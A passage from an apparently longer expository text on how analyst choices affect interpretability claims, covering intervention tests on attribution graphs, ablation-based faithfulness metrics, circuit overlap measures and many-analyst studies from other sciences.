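| Selection rule | How the analyst chose from the pool | Random prompts that the model gets right with less than 80% confidence, which Ameisen and colleagues used to test their replacement model |
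| Number tried | Every prompt for which the analyst opened a graph | The 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that Patel and colleagues annotated |
| Failures | Unreadable graphs and graphs that contradict the claim, counted separately | The multiple-choice question about World War II |
| Exact text | All words, prefixes and punctuation | "calc: 36+59=" |

The rule for selecting prompts can change what a result means. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy predictions when they tested how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original. Their figure of about 50% therefore applies to fairly uncertain predictions, and would probably have been higher if they had included the easy ones.

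A success rate also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the pool. Patel and colleagues' program found the right state or country for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, but this isn't evidence of how well it would do on rhymes or sums. Analysts also need to record the exact text of a prompt, even when it seems obvious. Hanna and colleagues' paper, for example, gives two wordings for the Dallas prompt.

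Counting the prompts tried is harder during informal exploration, when an analyst may change a word, look at the graph and change it back. If the log is incomplete, the analyst can still support the final claim by testing it on new prompts. For example, an analyst who finds planning in one couplet can write down what would count as planning in others, draw 20 new couplets from a stated pool, and report all 20 results.

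## What intervention experiments can check

Analysts test the finished explanation on the original model, which is a good answer to doubts about their prompts, thresholds and groups. If changing the "Texas" features changes Haiku's answer as the diagram predicts, it matters less how the analyst arrived at the diagram. But the test only helps if a poor diagram would probably fail it, and the analyst makes several more choices while running it.

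### How the interventions work

In the simplest intervention, inhibition, the analyst multiplies the activity of some features by a factor, usually negative, and measures how later features and the output change. In a swap, the analyst also activates features that were inactive on the original prompt, usually ones from the graph of a similar prompt.

Cross-layer features make this harder because each one contributes to many layers. Suppose the analyst added a feature's changed contribution at every layer during an ordinary run. The change at layer 2 might already alter what layer 3 computes, so adding the feature's layer 3 contribution on top could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

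1. Run the model normally and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers.
3. In the saved MLP output of each layer in the range, replace the chosen features' contributions with the changed ones.
4. Run the model with those outputs held fixed up to the end of the range, then let the later MLP layers compute as usual. Keep the saved attention patterns throughout.

The change can't affect the outputs of the MLP layers within the range. If a feature in layer 1 changes and the range ends at layer 5, a feature in layer 3 will change too, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 will block some or all of its further effects. An alternative, iterative patching, includes these effects by recalculating the features within the range. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching because it tests a particular arrow more cleanly, and because errors can build up when the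 software repeatedly converts between features and the model's own activity.

### The Dallas tests

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups from the Dallas graph one at a time. For the swap, they made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the California features from it. They describe these effects:

| Intervention | Other groups | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
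| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | Words other than capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

The swap is the most persuasive of these tests. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason for California features to produce "Sacramento". The inhibition tests act as rough controls for each other. If inhibiting any large group of features simply disrupted the model, inhibiting the "Dallas" and "capital" groups would probably have had the same effects.

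Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places, and needed a stronger injection to change the output when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism. This is plausible, but raising the strength until the output changes makes success more likely under almost any explanation.

The same design works in at least one model that takes images as input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), suppressing Mars features and activating Earth features made the later features and the output Earth-related. People had again grouped the features by hand.

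### What fixing the groups first prevents

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the results, so they couldn't drop a feature from the "Texas" group because it made the swap fail, or rename a group to match its effect.

Forming the groups before running the interventions doesn't prevent analysts from fitting the groups to the graph. Analysts see the arrows while they form the groups, and the arrows predict the results of the interventions. Groups with strong arrows will therefore tend to pass if the graph is roughly accurate about the model. A pass supports the graph, but another grouping of the same graph might have passed too.

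The safeguard also doesn't cover the intervention layers and strengths, which the analyst can still adjust after seeing results, or the choice of which tests to publish. Readers have to trust that Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before seeing the results, because they did not register the groups in advance.

### Choosing the layers and the strength

For each group in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the layer range that made inhibition lower the score of "DAG" the most. This biases the test in favour of the explanation. Suppose an irrelevant group had a 5% chance of showing a convincing effect with any one layer range. If ten ranges were tried and their results were independent, the chance of a convincing effect with at least one would be about 40%. Real layer ranges overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but measuring it requires running the same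 search on irrelevant groups.

Analysts have a good reason to vary the range of layers. The "Analytics" features affect the output mainly through groups such as "say _A" (for saying "A" in second place), which are in layers 13 and later. Once the range includes those layers, constrained patching blocks this route, so the effect should shrink. A badly chosen range could hide a real mechanism, but an analyst could use the graph to predict where the effect should shrink and choose the range in advance. Publishing the effect for every range, as Ameisen and colleagues did for "Analytics", also lets readers check the prediction.

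The strength is harder to choose. If a feature normally has activation *a* and the analyst multiplies it by *M*, its activation changes by (*M* − 1) × *a*. For an activation of 4:

| Factor | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 |
| −5 | −20 | −24 |

Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so the last two settings put the model in states it wouldn't reach by itself. Ameisen and colleagues often need such settings because switching the features off doesn't change the output enough. For swaps, they often raise the new features well above their typical activity. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra strength makes up for the rest.

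In the acronym example, inhibiting "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group having only one feature and partly to it acting on the output indirectly, through the "say DA_" group. An analyst might have removed the step from the diagram after testing only at −1, or thought it as important as the others after testing only at −5. Because Ameisen and colleagues published both results, readers can see that the step is real but weak.

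The intervention strength a group needs depends partly on how many features the analyst put in it. If two analysts group the same features differently, a factor of −1 tests one grouping more severely than the other.

Inhibiting a whole group also can't show which of its members matter. A group with one important feature and five irrelevant ones could pass as easily as the important feature alone. Birardi and Paulo ran into a version of this problem when the program's large groups and the much smaller human ones did about equally well at changing the answer to "Austin". They searched for a good strength, for the random controls as well, starting at a factor of 20. If that failed, the program tried a coarse series of other strengths and then up to six more near the point where the output changed fastest.

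### Arrows that are almost certain to pass

Some results of constrained patching are nearly automatic. In the invented example from the first section, a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, whose total input is 3. Inhibiting the Dallas feature at −1 changes its activation by −8, so the Texas feature's input falls by 4, to −1, and the Texas feature switches off. This result follows from the same weight that the software used to draw the arrow from Dallas to Texas, so it does little to confirm the arrow.

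Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph when attention is frozen. If the range ends at the target feature's layer, they are certain to agree, because none of the MLP layers in between can respond. Birardi and Paulo let attention patterns change during their swaps, so their results depend less on this artefact.

If A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, inhibiting A automatically lowers B. Checking whether C and the word respond as predicted is informative, because the original model has to compute those effects itself. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways these predictions can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm the predicted effect, or the indirect effect may exist only in the replacement model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

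In the Dallas tests, the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may be partly automatic, depending on the features' layers and where the range ends. The switch to "Sacramento" is not automatic, so it deserves much more weight than the first arrow in the diagram.

Addition allows an even more specific prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6 in 36+59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was that of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The first result alone would have suggested that the diagram could predict exactly which wrong answer Haiku would give. They report both results and warn readers not to make too much of such numbers.

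To test where Haiku plans a rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at one token position after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The other positions are a useful comparison, because a "green" feature strong enough to force its word into the poem from anywhere should have worked there too.

### How well the graphs predict changes overall

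Ameisen and colleagues also tested features individually, which avoids the problem of groups. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activity. The layer range ran from the switched-off feature's layer to two layers later. They call this rule arbitrary, but they used it for every feature. The rank correlation between the graph's predicted influence and the measured change averaged 0.72.

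This is fairly strong evidence that the graphs pick out real connections, though the figure probably overstates their accuracy somewhat. Some of the target features lie within the fixed range, where direct effects are automatic. The comparison also ignores signs, so it can't detect cases where the graph shows a positive arrow but the real effect is negative.

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the small 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, then compared the direction and size of the resulting changes in their internal states at each later layer. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over the following layers, the directions gradually became less similar, and the sizes could diverge drastically, especially with larger transcoders.

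So the effects that provide a real test are often the ones that the graphs predict least accurately. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies mostly check only whether a group becomes more or less active, or which word the model outputs, usually at the layer with the largest effect. A graph can pass such tests even if it gets the size of most effects wrong.

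### Ablation details and faithfulness scores

Researchers had already found similar problems with the older kind of circuit. They usually tested these circuits by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model's activity. They called a circuit faithful if it could do what the full model does with everything else ablated.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in such a test, including what to ablate, at which token positions, and what to replace it with. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same set of choices.

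Their main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains after the ablation:

faithfulness = (score of "Mary" − score of "John" in the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

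Wang and colleagues got 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Insert activity from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average | Higher |
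| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead than the whole model did.

Even the last change in the table, which is only arithmetic, can be large. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 1.75 / 2.5, or 70%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 150%, gives 100%.

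Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations can test different tasks. They studied a tiny model whose program is known: it reports the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with zeros destroys this information, so the connection seems necessary, but replacing it with activity from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Both results are correct, and a researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

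Later work confirms that the choice of ablation method affects some results more than others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that under mean ablation, circuits for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. Circuits that held up under a change of method generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests that small circuits are the most vulnerable to such a change.

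*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways to find backup attention heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ablating heads one at a time identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that accounts for interactions between heads scored 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacement values. A better-designed test can therefore be less sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

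Some findings stay the same under every ablation method the researchers tried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads restored ordinary addition on every test example, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each example.

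A high score may also mean that the test was easy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get by inserting activity from other prompts than by inserting averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. Different tests can also favor different circuits. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of heads did best in several languages when the researchers kept only those heads, yet removing it did much less damage than removing a rival set.

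These results don't apply directly to the Haiku tests, which change groups inside the diagram and leave the rest of the model alone. The tests can show that a group matters, but not that the groups in the diagram are enough to produce the answer. Replacing a value with zero also means something different here, because zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, but the normal state of most transcoder features. The negative factors in the Haiku tests are a less natural choice than zero.

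### Telling rival explanations apart

A test can decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. For example, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built two-layer network that checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's activity perfectly without using any second-layer features, so its graph went straight from the inputs to the answer. If that graph were right, the second layer wouldn't need anything from the first. Cutting the link between them broke the network, which ruled the graph out.

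The researchers found a similar conflict in Gemma-2 2B, which completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph also included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting those features changed the answer to "selling", so they seem to matter. The researchers still don't claim to know which graph is right, because they have no independent knowledge of how Gemma completes the passage. They recommend cutting the link between layers here too, although this is much harder in a real model.

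Rival groupings of the same graph are harder to tell apart because they usually share most of their features. Inhibiting each complete group would probably give similar results, so the analyst should test the features on which the groupings disagree. For instance, one analyst might keep the feature for law and government in Haiku's "Texas" group, while another might put it in a separate group for Texan government. Both would expect inhibiting it to make "Austin" less likely on the original prompt, so testing the groupings would take a different prompt, such as one about the largest city in the state containing Dallas.

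| Prompt | If the feature represents Texas | If it represents Texan government |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state | "Austin" becomes less likely | "Austin" becomes less likely |
| Largest city in the state | "Houston" becomes less likely | "Houston" barely changes |

The test also needs a matched control, because random features are too easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits ranked above all 100 random sets of connections of the same size, so this comparison couldn't separate better circuits from worse ones. A better control would be a feature unrelated to Texas that has similar influence and is in a nearby layer.

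The analyst should use the same layers and strengths for the disputed feature and the control, and choose them on other prompts. If the analyst does search for the best setting, the control needs the same search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) extends this idea with a statistical test that repeats the entire selection procedure on data with exchanged labels. The test shows how good a result the search would find by chance, but passing it doesn't prove that the selected components are the only ones that would work.

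Finally, the analyst has to report every result. With 20 prompts of each kind and three strengths, there would be 120 results for the disputed feature and 120 for the control. Suppose "Houston" became less likely only at the highest strength, and the control feature had the same effect. If the analyst published only the disputed feature's results at that strength, they would appear to show that it represents Texas, even though the full results are inconclusive.

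## When two different graphs support the same mechanism

An analyst who changes the prompt, the threshold or the groups will nearly always get a different graph. The explanation may still be the same, because graphs with few nodes in common can support the same claim. Nearly identical nodes don't guarantee the same claim either, so the analyst needs a criterion for what counts as the same explanation.

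The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the share of the combined items of two sets *A* and *B* that appear in both:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose a small graph for the Dallas prompt has five nodes: a Dallas feature, a capital feature, two Texas features and the output "Austin". The Dallas feature activates both Texas features. The Texas features and the capital feature each promote "Austin", so the graph has five edges. The table compares this graph with two other invented ones.

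| Other graph | Node overlap | Edge overlap | "Texas comes before Austin" | "Texas is the only route from Dallas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has two different Texas features | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/9 = 0.11 | Supported | Supported |
| Adds an arrow from Dallas to "Austin" | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | Supported | Contradicted |

The graph with the lower overlap supports both claims, while the one that looks almost the same as the original contradicts one of them.

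### Four criteria

Overlap is only one of the criteria an analyst could use, and each criterion is sensitive to different choices.

| Criterion | Two graphs count as the same if | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | They share most nodes or edges | Transcoder, pruning, size of the units, ranking rules |
| Preserved output | Each reproduces the model's answer by itself | Prompts, scoring, what replaces the rest of the model |
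| Ordered steps | They have the same steps in the same order | Groups, labels, transcoder |
| Response to interventions | They predict the same results, and the model confirms them | Layers, strength, which effects the analyst measures |

Overlap is the easiest measure to calculate, but it doesn't work for graphs from different transcoders unless someone first matches their features. It also falls when one graph is simply larger than the other, as with Parekh's nested graphs.

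Circuits for different tasks can look more alike than circuits from different analyses of the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one of these methods found circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers. With the same method, a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples. For circuits made of individual neurons, the median was 4%. Whether a task seems to have a stable circuit can therefore depend mostly on the size of the units.

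The order of the steps is closer to what mechanism claims are about. Of Ameisen and colleagues' two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, one has seven Copenhagen features in a row and the other has all of them at layer 1. The graphs match on this criterion if a run of similar features counts as one step, but not if the claim is about how many times the model processes the information. The weakness of this criterion is that the analyst groups the features into steps, so two people who both expect a Texas step may both draw one, even if the features in it do something else.

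Interventions depend less on how the analyst drew the graph. But two graphs that predict the same results for every experiment run so far can still predict different results for a new one.

### Tied attention heads in a proof task

Whether two circuits look the same sometimes depends on a detail of the comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of *p* and *q*, the model has to output the command that proves "*p* and *q*". Four of the nine tasks need one rule, and the other five combine several. They generated the problems from fixed rules with random names, so they knew the structure of every task.

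Their main comparison was between an ordinary 8-layer model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both after reinforcement learning. They ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them and compared each model's top ten. They also compared the top ten groups of connections, where a group contains connections between the same types of component in the same layer. These are the results for problems that both models solved:

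| Compared items | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by position in the list | 0.666 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 |

An overlap of 0.666 is equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight items. But many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by list order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap almost disappeared, although the circuits and the scores hadn't changed.

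In July 2026, an earlier abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* listed the set of selected heads as one of two summaries that "stay stable". A tie-breaking rule that few readers would think to ask about had produced this result, which was one of the paper's main conclusions. The revised paper no longer makes the claim.

The other summary, a ranking of three training conditions by circuit size, held up better. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit, which were a compact one, a wider one with more of the surrounding connections, and the smallest one they tested that kept the model's loss within a limit. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the compact extraction or changed how the other two represented attention. But the ranking for the third kind changed when they raised the loss limit from 0.04 to 0.08, so two analysts who chose different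 limits could disagree about which condition gives the larger circuit.

The study covers one artificial family of tasks, and the main overlap figures come from 16 matched cases in one pair of models. Sheng and Fu trained the two models separately, so there is no particular reason to expect head 5 in one to do the same job as head 5 in the other. Low overlap between heads is therefore weak evidence that the models solve the proofs differently. Two attribution graphs of the same model with the same transcoder don't have this problem, because a given feature is the same unit in both.

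### Circuits that preserve the output

Another approach is to compare how faithful the circuits are to the model's output, ignoring their parts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score based on output probabilities identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits. They defined the better circuit as the one that more reliably reproduced the full model's behaviour on new prompts.

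One study used four automated methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. When it replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A separate experiment in the study used circuits made by swapping some connections in a published one. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. The circuits and their results on new prompts were the same both times, so the difference came from the replacement alone.

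Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals disturb the parts of the model that remain. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections also held on new prompts. The high success rate is less surprising because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the largest restorations put back about 80% of the eligible groups of connections. More convincingly, restoring only about 5% of the groups was enough to correct the ranking in 60 pairs.

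These wrong rankings often made little practical difference. For circuits found by automated methods, when the signals came from other prompts, the preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse. Geng and colleagues also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, so even a perfect score would show only that two circuits behave alike.

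A stricter test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), this worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants of the same task. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly passed a similar test despite their low overlap. Analysts therefore can't safely assume either result for a new task.

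### Many perfect explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may meet even very strict criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

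Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

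They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they copied these neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. This test is the small-scale equivalent of a swap like the one from Texas to California, and it didn't single out one algorithm.

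The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These totals exaggerate the problem for most mechanism claims, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. A claim like "the model finds Texas before Austin" doesn't depend on which neurons do this. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are more worrying, because those explanations differ on what the network computes.

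It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few experiments that could distinguish two algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so its behavior might have fewer competing explanations, but nobody can list all the explanations to check.

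### Weak evidence or different levels of description

One interpretation of these results is that a single graph is weak evidence for a mechanism, because the same method could have produced a different graph that fits equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make this argument for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for circuits that could complete the sentence about John and Mary with all connections outside the circuit set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones.

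Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 0.041. They call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. They conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that none should be called *the* mechanism.

Some of their other results suggest that the circuits are less separate than the overlap implies. Removing the first circuit from the full model left all but 96 of the second circuit's connections in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working, unless the rest of the model interfered with it.

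They also ran the search 20 times and found only 11 connections common to all the circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 alone were enough to get more than 90% of the prompts right. Circuits with an overlap of only 0.0015 can therefore share a core that is sufficient for most prompts. The core isn't strictly necessary, though, because when Chen and colleagues analysed the two possible orders of the names separately, they found working circuits without its three most important connections.

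The other interpretation is that several descriptions can all be correct because they describe the model at different levels. For example, "it sorts the list" and "it sorts the list from smallest to largest" don't contradict each other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize this by defining two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They argue that this criterion only makes sense at a chosen level of detail.

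To test the idea, Sun and Toneva built transformers that use six known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers, and two count them to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each and measured whether two algorithms could be told apart by the models' internal activity, on a scale where 1 means that they couldn't. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones. So the sorting algorithms differ in detail but are clearly related, which a label of "same" or "different" would miss. However, the method compares whole models, so it can't be used to decide between two graphs of the same model.

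Both interpretations can be right, but for different pairs of graphs. If merging some features in the more detailed graph gives the simpler one, including its arrows, the two probably describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. For example, a graph with separate boxes for Texan cities and Texan government is compatible in this way with one that has a single Texas box.

If merging doesn't help, the analyst needs an experiment for which the graphs predict different results. Suppose one graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" and another has a path straight from Dallas to "Austin". The model might also use both paths, so the analyst should block each separately and then both together.

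| Effect on "Austin" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only blocking the Texas route makes it less likely | The direct graph is wrong or describes a minor route |
| Only blocking the direct route makes it less likely | The Texas graph is wrong or describes a minor route |
| Blocking either route makes it less likely | The model needs both, and each graph is incomplete |
| Only blocking both makes it less likely | Either route is enough, or one is a backup |

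For the last result, the analyst would also have to check whether both routes were active in the normal run, to rule out that one is only a backup for the other. If no feasible experiment can distinguish the two graphs, the evidence supports only what they have in common.

An analyst who claims a mechanism therefore has to state which differences would count against the claim. A graph with different Texas features or an additional shortcut wouldn't count against the claim that Haiku uses Texas to find Austin. But that claim would be weakened if swapping in California features didn't make "Sacramento" more likely, or if swapping in unrelated features of similar influence made it just as likely. The stronger claim that Texas is the only route would fail if even one shortcut worked. The analyst should write these conditions down before comparing the graphs, because afterwards they could dismiss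 almost any difference as a detail.

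## Evidence from other sciences on analyst choices and recorded analyses

Even an analyst who writes down in advance what would count against a claim may not know how often a colleague would have made a different claim from the same graph. Researchers could find out by having several people interpret one attribution graph independently, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

The closest evidence is a check of annotator agreement in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026). Two people independently sorted attribution results for a language model's mistakes into three categories. They agreed on 71.4% of 21 mistakes from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions (95% confidence interval: 50% to 86%). After they discussed what the categories meant, agreement rose to 88.2%. People would probably agree less on a whole graph, because grouping and naming hundreds of features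 is much harder than choosing one of three ready-made categories.

Researchers in other fields have run the full experiment on ordinary statistical data.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about whether activity in particular brain regions tracked features of the gambles, such as the possible gain. The teams analyzed the data as they normally would, and no two used the same procedure.

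For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect. For three others, 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%.

An analysis like this first gives every point in the brain a score and then applies a threshold to decide which points count as active, much as a program ranks the nodes of a graph before pruning it. Before the threshold, many teams had similar maps. For each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had maps with an average correlation of 0.44 to 0.85 with each other. After the threshold, the median overlap between teams was at most 0.06, counting only points that at least one team had marked as active. The low overlap is probably due partly to differences in how many points teams marked as active, which ranged from zero to tens of thousands.

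Differences in threshold don't explain all the variation. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold rule and the same definition of each region to all the maps, the answers varied about as much as before.

The smoothness of a team's map best predicted a positive answer, but it explained only a little of the variation. Several steps affected smoothness, including how teams modelled head movement, and the amount of smoothing a team deliberately applied didn't predict its answer. A complete list of settings therefore might not have revealed the strongest predictor, which a reader could have measured from the maps. The choice of software and the correction for multiple tests also seemed to matter, but the evidence for both was inconsistent.

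Some of the variation came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to those of the main cluster, and four of the seven had used models that didn't properly separate the effect of the gain from general activity during the task.

Only one of the nine hypotheses had an effect that most teams reported, but pooling all the maps gave evidence for four, so the most common answer among analysts isn't always the best supported one.

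### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered about 146,000 pairs of players and referees. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, an estimate that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

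The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect. The range exaggerates the disagreement, because 22 estimates were between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 79.

The teams' confidence intervals are more worrying than the range of their estimates. From the same data, one team reported a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.03 and another reported 1.70 to 1.72. A confidence interval only covers the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has chosen a method. Neither team accounted for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data, and this omission can make an interval far too narrow.

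The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, which probably explains part of the spread. One team leader found that controlling for a player's league and club might have made the effect insignificant for some teams. The analysts then argued about whether these controls were defensible, since the data gave only each player's current league and club, while the red cards came from his whole career. The type of statistical model also made some difference.

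Silberzahn and colleagues found evidence that the variation in results wasn't due to bias or lack of skill. The analysts' beliefs before they saw the data didn't predict their results. Results varied about as much among teams with more statistical expertise as among the others, and the same was true of teams whose methods their peers rated highly. The teams had also read each other's comments on their methods before submitting their final analyses.

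Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the 29 teams could each have registered a different plan. Fixing the groups before the interventions, as Lindsey and colleagues did, has the same limitation, because another team could have fixed different groups.

At the end of the project, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship whose cause was unknown. They were much less willing to attribute it to biased referees, rating their agreement with that explanation at an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They largely agreed that the effect existed but not on its cause, which is what a mechanism claim is about.

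Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in results in studies like these. The reversed brain maps and the implausibly narrow intervals give their argument some support, although such mistakes don't account for most of the disagreement in either study.

### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis avoids the expense of recruiting dozens of teams. One team lists all the choices a competent analyst could defend, runs every combination and reports all the results. *Visualizing vastness* describes the aim as showing the analyst's preferred estimate next to the range of estimates that other reasonable choices would have given.

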